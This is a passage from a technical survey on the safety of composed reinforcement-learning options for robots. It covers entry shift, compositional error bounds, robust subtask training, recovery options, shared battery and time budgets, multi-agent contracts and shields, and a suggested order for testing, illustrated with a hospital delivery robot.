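Finally, the experiments assume that the safety rules are correct and the sensors are noise-free. Neither is likely in a real building. The rules in LogiCity treat stopping as always safe, but a delivery robot that stops in a lift doorway may trap somebody inside. The logic program can handle uncertain readings only if the sensors report their uncertainty correctly. If the car's sensors had given a 5% chance of an obstacle when the true chance was 80%, the shield would have rated accelerating as 95.5% safe instead of 28%.

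In LogiCity, the critic's only inputs are the agent's two coordinates and whether it is school time, which is enough because the danger there follows a fixed pattern. In an office, a critic with only position and time as inputs would give "cross the corridor" the same score whether the corridor was empty or full of people. The delivery robot's critic therefore needs the current positions and speeds of nearby people as inputs, and its training data must include crowded corridors.

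## When an option starts from states it was not tested on

Suppose an option has 200 entry states, and it always succeeds from 199 of them and always fails from the other one. Its success rate is 99.5% when engineers test it from entry states drawn uniformly at random, but it drops to zero in service if the preceding option always stops in the state it fails from.

*Entry shift* is a difference between the states an option starts from in training or testing and the states it starts from in the composed agent. It is the main reason separate checks mislead, because it can make a test result no longer hold even when the test was done correctly.

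A short calculation shows how much damage the shift can do. Let $\mu(s)$ be the share of test runs that start in state $s$, $\nu(s)$ the share of starts in service, and $f(s)$ the probability that the option fails from $s$. Then

$$\sum_s \nu(s) f(s) \ \le\ r \sum_s \mu(s) f(s), \qquad r = \max_s \frac{\nu(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

The failure rate in service is at most $r$ times the failure rate in the tests. In the example, the bad state accounts for 1/200 of the test runs and all of the starts in service, so $r$ is 200 and the limit is 200 times 0.5%, or 100%. If no state were more than twice as common in service as in the tests, the limit would be 1%. If the option meets a state in service that never occurred in the tests, $r$ is infinite and the tests give no limit. This happened in the corridor accident, where every test began from a standstill.

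Neary and colleagues' theorem doesn't need $r$, because it requires a success rate that holds from the worst entry state. Engineers who have only average success rates need another way to account for the starting states.

### Rooms with entrances and exits

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, make the starting states part of the model. They assume that engineers have a map of the environment, such as the floor plan of a warehouse, but don't know exactly how things move inside each room. Each room is an MDP with two additions:

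- The *entrance function* gives, for each door, a probability distribution over the states in which the agent may start when it comes in that way.
- The *exit function* gives, for each door, the set of states from which the agent leaves through it.

A state describes everything relevant in the room, not just the agent's position. In one of their examples, the agent always enters at the same square, but a moving adversary may be in any of several places, so the agent has several possible starting states.

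For each exit from a room, the agent learns a low-level policy that must take it through that exit without entering an unsafe state. These policies are options with reach-avoid requirements. Whenever the agent enters a room, a planner chooses which exit the agent should aim for.

The planner can't always choose correctly if it knows only which room the agent is in. Delgrange and colleagues describe a room that the agent can enter from two neighbouring rooms. If the agent comes from one of them, the policy for the right-hand exit takes it into unsafe states, so the planner must choose the upper exit. If the agent comes from the other, the planner must choose the right-hand exit. A planner without memory makes the same choice in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Delgrange and colleagues prove that remembering which room the agent has just left is enough for the planner to choose correctly.

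With this memory, the planner can use a separate success rate for each entrance. Suppose the delivery robot crosses a lobby successfully 99.9% of the time when it comes from the ward, but only 90% when it comes from the lift, where people are waiting. A single average of about 95% would be too low for the ward entrance and too high for the lift entrance.

However, the model assumes that the distribution of starting states in a new room depends only on the door, not on the agent's exact state when it left the old room. A robot that leaves the lift at full speed would have the same distribution of starting speeds as one that rolls out slowly, so the model would not have captured the cause of the corridor accident. Engineers could get round this by treating fast and slow arrivals as separate entrances on the map.

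### Measuring the error in one room

To calculate success rates, Delgrange and colleagues train an abstract model of each room along with the policies. A neural network $\phi$ maps each real state to one of finitely many abstract states, and the policy chooses its actions from the abstract state alone. A program can then compute exactly how well the policy does in the abstract model. The result is useful only if the model predicts the real room accurately.

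The *transition loss* measures the error in these predictions:

$$L_P = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[D\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\ \bar{P}(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big)\right].$$

Here $\phi P$ is the true distribution of the next abstract state, and $\bar{P}$ is the model's prediction. $D$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. If a robot moves forward with probability 0.9 and slips otherwise, but the model gives moving forward a probability of 0.8, the distance is 0.1. The loss is the average distance over the states and actions that occur in training.

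Small errors at each step can add up over a run. Let $V$ be the discounted probability of success in the real room, in which a success after $k$ steps counts as $\gamma^k$, and let $\bar{V}$ be the same quantity in the abstract model. If an episode lasts $T$ steps on average, then

$$|V - \bar{V}| \ \le\ \frac{L_P\,T}{1-\gamma}.$$

### From the rooms to the whole agent

The transition loss is an average over training states, so entry shift affects it too. For example, the agent might start anywhere in a room with equal probability during training but enter only through the doors in service. It may then spend most of its time in a few states where the model is inaccurate. Delgrange and colleagues note that in the worst case, the loss in training may be completely unrelated to the loss in the composed agent.

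They therefore add an *entrance loss*, which measures how wrong the abstract model is about the states in which the agent enters each room:

$$L_I = \mathbb{E}_{R,d}\left[D\big(\phi I_R(\cdot \mid d),\ \bar{I}_R(\cdot \mid d)\big)\right].$$

$I_R(\cdot \mid d)$ is the real entrance function of room $R$ for direction $d$, and $\bar{I}_R$ is the learned one. The average is over the rooms and directions that occur when the whole agent runs. Their main theorem then gives, for the whole agent,

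$$|V - \bar{V}| \ \le\ \frac{\left(L_I + K\,\mathbb{E}_{R,d}\big[L_P^{R,d}\big]\right)T}{1-\gamma},$$

where $L_P^{R,d}$ is the transition loss from training in room $R$ with exit direction $d$, and $K$ is a constant that accounts for the shift between training and service.

The theorem justifies training the rooms separately. If both losses shrink towards zero, the prediction for the whole agent becomes exact, even though nobody has trained the agent as one piece. But the theorem holds only if the states that the composed agent keeps visiting in a room also keep occurring in that room's training. It doesn't apply, for example, if the robot moves fast in service but never did in the training corridor.

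### How large the bound is

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooter game *Doom*, with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99. The smallest transition loss was 0.48 in the grid world and 0.32 in ViZDoom. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives 48 and 32, even before multiplying by the episode length. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in either case. To guarantee an error below 0.1 with 50-step episodes, the loss would have to be less than 0.00002.

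Sampling error alone would make the bound useless. The reported estimates have a tolerance of 0.01 at 95% confidence, which takes about 15,000 sampled steps. Even if the estimated loss were zero, the true loss could be as high as 0.01, and dividing that by $1-\gamma$ gives 1.

The reported losses are also upper estimates, and the true losses may be much smaller. The true transition probabilities are unknown, so the program averages the probabilities that the model gave to what actually happened next, and subtracts that average from 1. Suppose an adversary turns left or right with equal probability, and the model predicts exactly that. The true loss is zero, but the estimate is 0.5, because the model gave each outcome a probability of 0.5. Both test environments contain adversaries that move at random, so some of the reported loss may come from this randomness rather than from model error.

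The constant $K$ can make the bound much larger still. Let $r$ now be the largest factor by which any starting state is more or less common in service than in training, and let $n$ be the number of states. When the same starting states occur in both, the formula for $K$ contains the factor $r^n$. With $r = 1.1$ and only 100 states, this factor is about 13,800. In ViZDoom, $n$ is vastly larger than 100 because each state includes an image.

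A much smaller factor would be enough. The shift changes only where each visit to a room begins, and the same policy then runs in the same room. The average number of times the agent passes through any state during a visit can therefore rise by a factor of at most $r$, and the average length of a visit can fall by a factor of at most $r$. The share of time the agent spends in that state can then rise by a factor of at most $r^2$, which is 1.21 for $r = 1.1$, however many states there are. With this factor, a small entry shift would hardly matter, but the transition losses would still make the bound vacuous.

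### Predictions beside results

The predictions can still be good when the bound is empty. Delgrange and colleagues also ran the complete agents and compared the results with the predictions. In each environment they trained four policies, one for each direction, and used them in every room. For the grid world, they trained in one with nine rooms and reused the policies and abstract models unchanged in larger grid worlds with more adversaries. The last two columns of the table give discounted success probabilities.

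| Setting | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life point | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 life points | 70% | 0.4343 | 0.01 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 3 life points | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 life points | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 life points | 2.7% | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 |
| ViZDoom, 8 adversaries at the start | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
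| ViZDoom, 14 adversaries | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| ViZDoom, 20 adversaries | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

All three ViZDoom predictions are within the reported spread of the observed values, and they fall as the number of adversaries increases.

The grid-world predictions are too high in every setting, and in the second row the prediction is 43 times the observed value. At that row's success rate of 70%, the observed value of 0.01 means that successful runs lasted at least 420 steps on average, while the predicted 0.4343 would correspond to about 50 steps. Delgrange and colleagues consider the grid-world predictions consistent with the results because each lies between the observed value and the undiscounted success rate. This test is lenient, because any prediction between 0.01 and 0.70 would have passed it in the second row.

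These results don't show how much of the error comes from entry shift, because an inaccurate abstract model would have the same effect. The losses may indicate which predictions to trust. They were clearly lower in ViZDoom for three of the four directions and almost equal for the fourth. Two environments are too few to rely on this, so engineers should compare predictions with complete runs before using them to choose a route.

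### Training from more starting states

The most direct remedy is to widen the entry set and train the option from all of it. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) offers some evidence for this from real robots. On 13 tasks of two to five steps each, a system that ran every step as a separate subtask made more progress than one fine-tuned on complete instructions. The paper attributes the advantage to both the separate subtasks and the broader range of starting states. It is therefore unclear how much the starting states contributed, and progress on a task does not measure safety.

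A wider entry set takes more training, and the same network has to handle more situations. A proof also takes more computation, because there are more pieces of the entry set to check.

Training the option cannot help if the robot starts too fast to stop in time, as in the corridor accident. The earlier option or the high-level policy has to prevent such a start.

### Training for the worst next option

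An option therefore also has to learn to end in a state that the next option can handle. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, studied this problem with a simulated F1/10 car that has one option for each of five kinds of track segment. When they trained each option only to reach the end of its segment, the car sometimes arrived in a state from which the next option had never started. More training can fix this if the state is merely unfamiliar, but it helps less if the car is close to a wall and facing it.

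Their solution is to train the options as if an adversary chose the order of the segments. An option that ends in state $s$ receives a final reward of

$$\min_{\sigma'} V(s,\sigma'),$$

where $V(s,\sigma')$ is the estimated value of continuing from $s$ with option $\sigma'$. Suppose the car can finish a right turn either in the middle of the track or faster and close to the wall. From the middle, the rest of the run is worth 8 if a straight comes next and 7 if either turn does. From beside the wall, it is worth 12 before a straight, 9 before a right turn and 2 before a left turn. On average, the finish beside the wall is slightly better, at 7.7 against 7.3. Its worst case is only 2, so the option learns to finish in the middle.

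Jothimurugan and colleagues turned this idea into two algorithms. ROSAC trains all the options together. After each segment, it usually continues with the option that has the lowest estimated value, and occasionally with a random one. AROSAC trains the options in parallel over several rounds, starting them each round from states where options finished in earlier rounds.

They tested the options on tracks of up to 25 segments and on a navigation task with up to five rooms. The order of subtasks was random in some tests, and in others a search program looked for the order the options handled worst. Both algorithms beat all four alternatives, and ROSAC did better than AROSAC. One alternative retrained the options on the states they actually met but didn't reward them for finishing in a good state for the next option. It couldn't complete long sequences, so matching the training states to those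 met in use was evidently not enough. In the navigation task, for instance, the agent sometimes left through the left half of a doorway, from which the right-hand exit of the next room was hard to reach.

In a further test on the navigation task, ROSAC chose the next option at random during training but kept the worst-case final reward. It still learned good options, although it needed more data. The final reward therefore seems to be the main reason ROSAC learns good options.

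The method has several limits as a safety measure:

- The proof that training converges to the best worst-case options covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, not the neural-network versions.
- The adversary chooses the order of the options but not their starting states. If an option rarely reaches the bad state in the 200-state example, the average value will barely reflect it.
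- Every option prepares for every possible successor, including ones that the high-level policy never chooses, and this may make it slower or more cautious than necessary. Engineers can restrict the adversary to realistic sequences, but then the high-level policy has to keep to those sequences in service.
- The set of options is fixed. A new option may be a worse successor than any existing one, so engineers have to reconsider how all the others finish.

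### Retesting from logged states

Once the high-level policy exists, engineers can run the composed agent in a simulator and record the state each time an option starts. They can then retest each option from a sample of these states. The sample reflects how often that version of the agent starts the option from each kind of state, so the average result is the relevant measure of the option's performance in that agent.

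A log can miss rare states. If a dangerous state accounts for 0.1% of starts, a log of 1,000 independent starts has a 37% chance of missing it. Starts from the same delivery are usually related, so a log of 1,000 starts from 50 deliveries may contain far less information than 1,000 independent starts would.

A sensible compromise is to draw half of the test runs from the log and half evenly from the whole entry set. If the log is representative, no logged state can be more than twice as common in service as in the test, so $r$ is at most 2. The evenly drawn half also covers states that the agent hasn't met yet. In the 200-state example, just over half of the test runs would start in the bad state, so the fault would be obvious immediately.

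The drawback is that engineers may have to repeat the work. If they retrain "enter the lift" because it fails from some logged states, it may finish in new places, which would make the log for "deliver upstairs" out of date. They would have to keep collecting new logs until the starting states stop changing, which may never happen.

### Refusing to start

The agent can also check the current state before each option and refuse to start one outside its entry set. This would have prevented the corridor accident if the robot had enough room to stop. Of these remedies, only this one can respond to a shift that nobody predicted.

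When an option is refused, something else must run in its place. The obvious fallback is to brake and wait, but braking has its own entry set. At 1 metre per second, the robot needs 1.3 metres of clear floor. If the lift doors open straight onto a crowd, the robot lacks that space and it is too late to refuse the next option. The previous option must therefore always finish in the entry set of either the next option or the fallback. Waiting too long also counts as failing the task, like any other timeout.

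The agent must be able to measure whether it is inside the entry set. If its speed sensor can be wrong by 0.05 metres per second and the limit is 0.5, it should refuse to start the option at any reading above 0.45. A very small entry set, like the F1/10 car's pre-regions, would lead to constant refusals on a real machine. The check also can't detect a state that engineers have wrongly included in the entry set, which is the fault in the 200-state example.

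Engineers should log every refusal along with the option that ran before it. If the robot refuses "cross the corridor" 30 times in a week, and "leave the lift" ran just before 28 of those refusals, they know to check the exit set of "leave the lift".

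## Early stopping, further training, shared resources and simultaneous options

Refusing to start an option outside its entry set protects the robot only at the start. Once running, the option may be interrupted before it finishes, or it may use up battery charge that a later option needs. A second robot may start an option in the same corridor. If any part of the agent keeps learning, the check used to establish the entry set may be out of date.

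### When an option stops early

A reach-avoid check covers only runs that end in the exit set. If something stops "cross the corridor" at step 30 of 40, the robot is partway down the corridor, probably at full speed, and the next option may never have started from that state.

A high-level policy can earn more reward by interrupting options before they finish. Let $Q^\mu(s,o)$ be the value of continuing option $o$ from state $s$ under high-level policy $\mu$, and let $V^\mu(s)$ be the value of choosing an option again there. Sutton and colleagues proved that if the agent interrupts options only in states where $Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s)$, its expected return never falls from any starting state. In one of their examples, an agent travels to a goal through a series of landmarks, with one option for reaching each. It takes 600 steps if it completes every option and 474 if it may interrupt them,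 because it can head for the next landmark before reaching the current one.

The second example is closer to the corridor accident. The task is to move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings it to rest at position 1, and the other takes it from any position beyond 0.5 to rest at position 2. Completing both options takes over 200 steps. With interruption, the task takes 121, because the mass no longer stops at position 1. Any safety argument that relied on the first option ending at rest would no longer apply.

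The theorem concerns expected return, and the chance of an accident can rise even when the return improves. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 1, a collision ends the run with no reward, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the robot finishes crossing the corridor, it is 60 steps from its reward and succeeds with probability 0.999, so its expected return is $0.99^{60} \times 0.999 = 0.547$. If it switches to "enter the lift" while still moving fast, it is 50 steps away and succeeds with probability 0.98, so its expected return is 0.593. Switching raises the return by 8% and makes a collision 20 times as likely.

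Engineers can keep most of the benefit of interruption by allowing it only in states that lie in the entry set of every option the high-level policy might choose there. The expected return still can't fall, because the theorem doesn't require the agent to stop in every state where stopping would increase it. The interrupted option's own check also remains useful, because ending a run early can't add a collision to the part already completed. However, each interruption adds a call, so a limit of 20 calls per shift has to include the extra ones.

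#### Recovery options

When a safety monitor stops an option, the robot can't wait for a convenient state. It needs a *recovery option*, which brings it back to a state where normal work can resume. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with two options. The task option may start in any risk-free state and stops when a constraint is violated. The recovery option may start wherever a constraint is violated and stops when none is. In the algorithm, a safety critic estimates future violations, and the recovery option takes over when the estimate for the next action exceeds a limit, ideally before any harm occurs.

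One of the two options may start in every state, but recovery can still start too late to succeed, for example when the robot is already too close to a person to brake in time. Like the braking fallback described earlier, a recovery option needs its own entry set and its own check, and the monitor has to trigger recovery while the robot is still inside that set. The limits for starting and ending recovery should also differ. If recovery starts when the estimated risk rises above 10% and ends as soon as it drops below 10%, the robot may switch back and forth every few steps.

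A recovery option can also have conflicting requirements. Zhou and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. With an existing recovery method, a high weight on staying upright made the recovery policy ignore obstacles, and a low weight made it collapse in front of them. Their method reduces the influence of the task reward during training wherever the critic predicts danger. It reduced collisions by 33% and reward by 5%, but did not make collapses less frequent. In a driving simulator, it reduced collisions by about two thirds and task reward by a third compared with the existing recovery method.

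Recovery must restore whatever the next option depends on, which may not be the robot itself. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm that performs three kitchen tasks in a row, such as opening a drawer and then placing a bowl. It focuses on the ten worst sequences. The skills in these sequences succeeded 79% of the time on average when tested alone. If their successes were independent, the arm would complete about half of the sequences, but it completed 7.6%. The main cause of the shortfall was what earlier skills had left behind, such as an open drawer or a displaced object.

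Wagh and colleagues added a monitor that detects when a skill has stopped making progress, and a recovery policy that restores the scene before the skill resumes. Together with some retraining of the skills, this raised the success rate to 26.5%, compared with 12.9% for moving the arm back to its starting position and trying again. When the simulator restored the scene perfectly, the rate was 51.8%, close to the rate expected from the separate tests. But a recovery option can also undo an earlier step, for example by closing a drawer that was opened so that the next task could put a bowl in it.

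After recovery, the agent must choose which option to resume. In *RecoveryChaining* (2024), a learned recovery policy makes this choice and sometimes finds unexpected solutions. In one example, a box was slipping in a robot's grip. The robot's skill for placing boxes was meant to start outside the shelf, but the recovery policy moved the box deep inside and started the skill there, so that the back of the shelf pushed the box straight. No check of the placing skill would have covered such a start, so engineers who rely on checked options should let recovery hand over only inside an option's entry set.

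*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes each skill by its intermediate states as well as its start and end. Including intermediate states in an option's specification is useful because an abort can leave the robot in one of them.

Engineers should log why each option ended (exit set reached, timeout, interruption or abort) and the exact state at that moment, so that they can find faults caused by early stops. *FRAMES* (2026) keeps a similar record of each failed subtask and uses it to choose the corrective action. Suppose the high-level policy interrupts 4% of crossings, and the next option fails 10% of the time after an interruption and 0.1% otherwise. That option then fails 0.5% of the time overall, five times the rate predicted from the tests. The log would show that four fifths of those failures came after an interruption.

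### When part of the agent keeps learning

Further training produces a new version of an option, which earlier checks don't cover. In a hierarchical agent, training at one level also affects learning at the others. The high-level policy learns from where each option stops and how long it takes, and both change when the option's policy changes. The options learn from the states in which the high-level policy starts them, and those states change as the high-level policy does. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*, because each level's learning problem keeps changing as the other levels learn. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows this in the equations that define the best values at each level, each of which contains the other level's policy. Klissarov and colleagues add that learned initiation sets have the same problem, so a set estimated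 early in training may be wrong by the end.

HIRO, the goal-conditioned algorithm from 2018, includes an early remedy for the effect on training. Its high-level policy learns from stored experience of the form "in this state I chose this goal, and the robot ended up there". Once the low-level policy has changed, the same goal may lead somewhere else, so the old record is misleading. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, replace the goal in each old record with one that would make the present low-level policy act as the old one did. If $a_i$ are the recorded actions and $\mu(s_i,g_i)$ are the actions the present policy would take, the new goal is the one that minimises

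$$\sum_i \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, g_i) \rVert^2,$$

where $g_i$ is the goal adjusted for the distance already covered. The algorithm tries only ten candidates: the original goal, the displacement that actually occurred and eight random goals near it.

Suppose the delivery robot's low-level policy used to drive at 0.5 m/s towards a goal 1 metre ahead. After more training, it drives at 1 m/s towards that goal and at 0.5 m/s towards a goal 0.5 metres ahead. The correction changes the goal in the old record from 1 metre to 0.5 metres, which makes the record useful again.

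A safety test is harder to reuse after the low-level policy changes. With the barrier function used earlier, the robot needs 0.55 metres of clear floor at 0.5 m/s and 1.3 metres at 1 m/s. If there is 1 metre of clear floor, the goal 1 metre ahead was safe with the old policy but is unsafe with the new one, even though the goal and the high-level policy are the same. Relabelling the old test as a test of the half-metre goal wouldn't be enough to establish safety, because the match is only approximate and covers only the states that the old run passed through.

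Training can also change where options end without visibly affecting reward. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), the high-level policy chooses both an option and how long to run it. Running an option once for 40 steps earns the same as running it twice for 20, apart from discounting. The training objective's bonus for varied choices encourages the policy to use both. The reward curve would stay flat while half the runs began to end in the middle of a corridor.

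The simplest precaution is to stop all training before the checks begin and deploy only that frozen version. Klissarov and colleagues describe training the components separately as a straightforward way to reduce non-stationarity, and it also makes checking easier. If a component changes later, engineers don't always have to start again.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| One option's policy or stopping rule | That option's own check, including its largest use of time and battery. If it still meets the same specification, worst-case results for the other options stand. Averages over logged starting states do not. |
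| The high-level policy | All average success rates, and every test of budgets and ordering. Worst-case results stand as long as the policy starts options only inside their entry sets. |
| A network that several options share | The checks of every option that uses it. |
| The list of options, through an addition | The new option's own check, and the fit between its entry and exit sets and those of every other option. |
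| A safety critic or monitor | Its accuracy, then tests of the complete agent with early stops. |

Some results apply to any policy, so they still hold after further training. Neary and colleagues' theorem holds for every high-level policy, and a barrier constraint limits the robot's acceleration whatever the network above it outputs. An agent that must keep learning after deployment should do so only under limits of this kind, and the learning process must not be able to change them.

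The log entry for each option call should include the version of every network involved, so that engineers can compare durations and end states between versions. If crossings have long averaged 40 steps with a standard deviation of 5, an average of 37 over the latest 100 is six standard errors below the long-run average, so something has changed even if every crossing succeeded. The cause may be outside the robot. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when a teammate's policy changes, the environment effectively changes for the other agents, even if the physical surroundings stay the same.

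### When options draw on the same budget

Options that each pass their own check can together exceed a shared budget, and one option can leave too little of that budget for the next. Engineers easily miss this because they usually test each option with a full battery and the full time allowance.

Suppose the delivery robot begins a round with 60% charge. Each delivery uses 12%, and returning to the charger from the top floor takes up to 20%. After four successful deliveries, the robot has 12% left and is stranded upstairs. "Return to charger" then fails, although the mistake was starting the fourth delivery.

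Tracking the remaining charge as part of the state makes a better rule possible. Let $b$ be the present charge, $u_o$ the most that option $o$ can use, and $v(s)$ the most the robot needs to reach the charger from state $s$. The high-level policy may start $o$ only if

$$b \ \ge\ u_o + \max_{s \in F_o} v(s),$$

where $F_o$ is the option's exit set. If a delivery can use up to 15%, the robot needs at least 35% to start one. It makes three deliveries, which bring it down to 24%, and then has to go back. If a monitor can abort the option, the maximum has to cover every state the option might pass through, because the robot may have to return from any of them.

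Recovery makes a time budget harder to keep. In *CarryOn* (2026), a system for robot assistance, recovery suspends the main policy and runs within the time that remains for the task. If the delivery robot's three options take 40, 25 and 35 steps and the limit is 150, it has 50 steps to spare. One 30-step recovery fits, but a second takes the total to 160, even though every option and recovery would have met its own time limit. Wagh and colleagues' system allows up to two recoveries per skill, each of up to 150 steps, which could add 900 steps to a sequence of three skills, or 45 seconds at 20 commands a second.

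The same gap can appear in a formal specification. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) gives each subtask a time limit and a required success probability. In its three benchmark tasks, each subtask had the same time limit as the whole team, for example 100 time steps. Three subtasks of 40 steps each would be within their own limits but together exceed the team's. The trained teams succeeded in every final test, so their subtasks were evidently fast enough, but the individual time limits did not guarantee this. In a fourth task, a maze, the limits were 50 steps per subtask and 1,000 for the team, which leaves room for 20 subtasks.

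Engineers should log the remaining budget at the start and end of every option. Typically, this problem shows up as an option that fails more often late in a round. If "return to charger" fails on 0.1% of calls early in a round and on 6% of calls after the fourth delivery, and then passes a retest with a full battery, the option is probably fine. The remedy is to add a minimum budget to the option's entry set and make the high-level policy keep enough in reserve. Retraining the option to use less charge helps only if the high-level policy doesn't use the saved charge for another delivery.

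### When several agents run options at once

Suppose one hospital robot holds a heavy fire door open while another drives through. "Hold the door" stops after 50 steps, and "drive through" takes 25. Both options pass their tests. If the second robot starts at step 30, the door begins to close at step 50, while the robot is still in the doorway and needs five more steps to get clear. The check on "drive through" assumed an open door, and nothing required the first robot to hold it open long enough.

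A contract can state such an assumption, but with several agents the assumptions may be circular. Robot A guarantees to keep left in the corridor provided that robot B keeps left, and B guarantees the same provided that A does. If both swerve into the middle, neither has broken its contract, because each assumption was false. Proving each contract separately would therefore not show that either robot keeps left.

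One way to avoid the circle is to put the agents in order, so that each relies only on guarantees from agents earlier in the list. Another is to prove all the guarantees at the same time. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) takes the second approach. Its simplest example has two agents that each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. An ordinary shield for each agent must account for anything the other might do, so neither agent may choose 1. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose either.

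The agents must also agree on which contract to follow. Under a second contract, agent 1 promises to choose 0 and agent 2 is free. Either contract is safe if both agents follow it. But if agent 1 follows the first while agent 2 follows the second, neither has to choose 0, so both may choose 1.

#### Certifying all the promises together

Adalat and colleagues begin with a safety requirement for the whole team and a set of promises, one per agent. A program first checks that the promises together imply the requirement. It then builds a model whose states include the environment and the status of every promise, and looks for a region that the team never has to leave:

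1. Start with all states of the model.
2. Remove every state in which an agent has already broken its promise.
3. Remove every state in which the program cannot give each agent a list of permitted actions such that all combinations of permitted actions lead to states that are still in the region.
4. Repeat step 3 until nothing more drops out.

If the starting state is still in the region, the contract is certified. Each agent then follows its own list and doesn't have to communicate while acting. The safety proof is by induction over time, since the team starts inside the region and every permitted combination of actions keeps it there. The proof doesn't assume that agents behave well, because each agent's list only permits actions that keep its promise. In effect, the region is an inductive invariant for the whole team. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference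 via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, also use contracts to prove safety, but they find a smaller invariant for each component and then combine them. They applied this to database protocols, not to learned policies.

Adalat and colleagues tested their method in six simulated environments. In one, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An ordinary shield has to keep the runner away from both doors, because either holder might walk off. Under the contract, the holders must stay until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through. In a warehouse environment, an unloaded robot must make way for one carrying a requested shelf. Whether a move counts as making way depends on what the other robot does in the same step, so separate shields could leave a robot with no permitted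 action.

In three of the six environments, no set of ordinary, separate shields could enforce the chosen requirement. In the other three, the contracts led to higher rewards than ordinary shields did, close to those of a centrally controlled team. The program considered up to 12,001 contracts per environment and certified between 1 and 390. A selection algorithm then tried the certified contracts during training and favoured those that earned the most reward. Switching contracts is safe because the algorithm does it only between episodes, when the environment resets to a state that the new contract covers.

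A hospital never resets, so robots there could change contracts only at an agreed moment when they are all in states that the new contract covers, such as when all are parked at their chargers. The guarantee also applies only to a finite model of the environment, and each agent must be able to work out its permitted actions from what it observes. These agents also choose single actions. With options, a promise may have to last for 40 steps, and an abort can break it halfway through. "Hold the door" therefore needs an exit condition that depends on whether the other robot is clear of the doorway, and a recovery option that keeps holding the door.

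#### Teams that take turns

Klukas and Neary avoid most of these difficulties by letting only one subtask run at a time. Their method extends the framework of Neary and colleagues to teams whose members have different abilities. Each contract specifies a time limit, a success probability, rules for what may come next, and a small automaton that tracks progress. Any agent that can meet the contract may perform the subtask, so the training algorithm must also assign each subtask to an agent.

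In the maze mentioned above, a king, a knight and a rook move as in chess and press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. After about 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded in only 1% of its attempts to press the first plate and 55% of its attempts to reach the throne. The algorithm then switched to another route and assigned several plates to different pieces. By 2.75 million steps, every subtask in the plan had an estimated success rate of 98% to 100%, and the team completed the maze in the one recorded run.

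On the three benchmark tasks, the method had 100% success in the final tests for all five random seeds. Competing methods took 7 to 11 times as long to run a training loop of similar nominal length, but they used neural networks while this method used simple tables, so the contracts may not explain the difference. Each success estimate behind the contracts came from 128 runs. Even if none of those runs failed, they would only support a success rate of at least 97.7% at 95% confidence, and Klukas and Neary state that their estimates are not certified lower bounds.

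The safety of the combination depends on the assumption that each waiting agent has an idle policy under which it neither changes the environment nor gets in the way of the working agents. This assumption holds in the maze because agents can share a square, and an idle piece stays on its plate. It would often be false in a hospital, where a robot waiting in a corridor narrows the space for everyone else, and one waiting in the lift keeps others out. Engineers could make it true by providing parking bays and requiring every option to end in one, though this would make journeys longer. Klukas and Neary list concurrent subtasks and interference from idle agents as future work, so their results don't show that two options are safe when they run together.

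#### Finding the fault in the logs

After an accident between two robots, each robot's log may look normal, so engineers need a shared clock and a record of which option each robot was running, which contract was in force and whether its assumptions held. They can then compare failure rates when the robots' options overlap and when they don't. If "drive through" fails 12 of the 400 times that another robot is using the same door (3%) and 2 of the 4,000 times that none is (0.05%), the interaction is almost certainly the cause.

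If nobody can certify a joint contract, the safest remedy is to keep the options from overlapping, for instance by letting a robot enter a corridor only after reserving it. The reservation must last until the robot has left the corridor, even if its option is aborted. People aren't bound by contracts, so any guarantee involving them must hold whatever they do, within physical limits such as a maximum walking speed.

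### An order for testing the composed agent

Engineers should add one complication at a time during testing, so that they can trace a new failure to its cause. Because several of these tests provoke accidents on purpose, engineers should run them in a simulator except where a step requires the real machine.

1. **Versions.** Compare every network with the version that passed its check, and repeat the checks in the table above for anything that has changed. Later results mean little if this step fails.
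2. **Ordinary runs.** Run one agent on complete tasks with a full battery and no forced stops. Compare its success rate with the prediction from the separate checks.
3. **Early stops.** Stop each option at every stage and let the agent continue. For a 40-step crossing, ten runs for each stopping point make 400 runs. Interrupt the recovery options as well.
4. **Low budgets.** Start with the smallest permitted charge and the least permitted time, then run the longest sequence the high-level policy can choose, with as many recoveries as the rules allow.
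5. **Two agents.** Vary the options and their relative timing. With five options per robot there are 25 pairs, and starting one robot between 40 steps before and 40 steps after the other, at intervals of five steps, gives 17 timings, or 425 combinations. Then park an idle robot in the most awkward places, and make one robot break its promise to find out whether the other can still stop safely.
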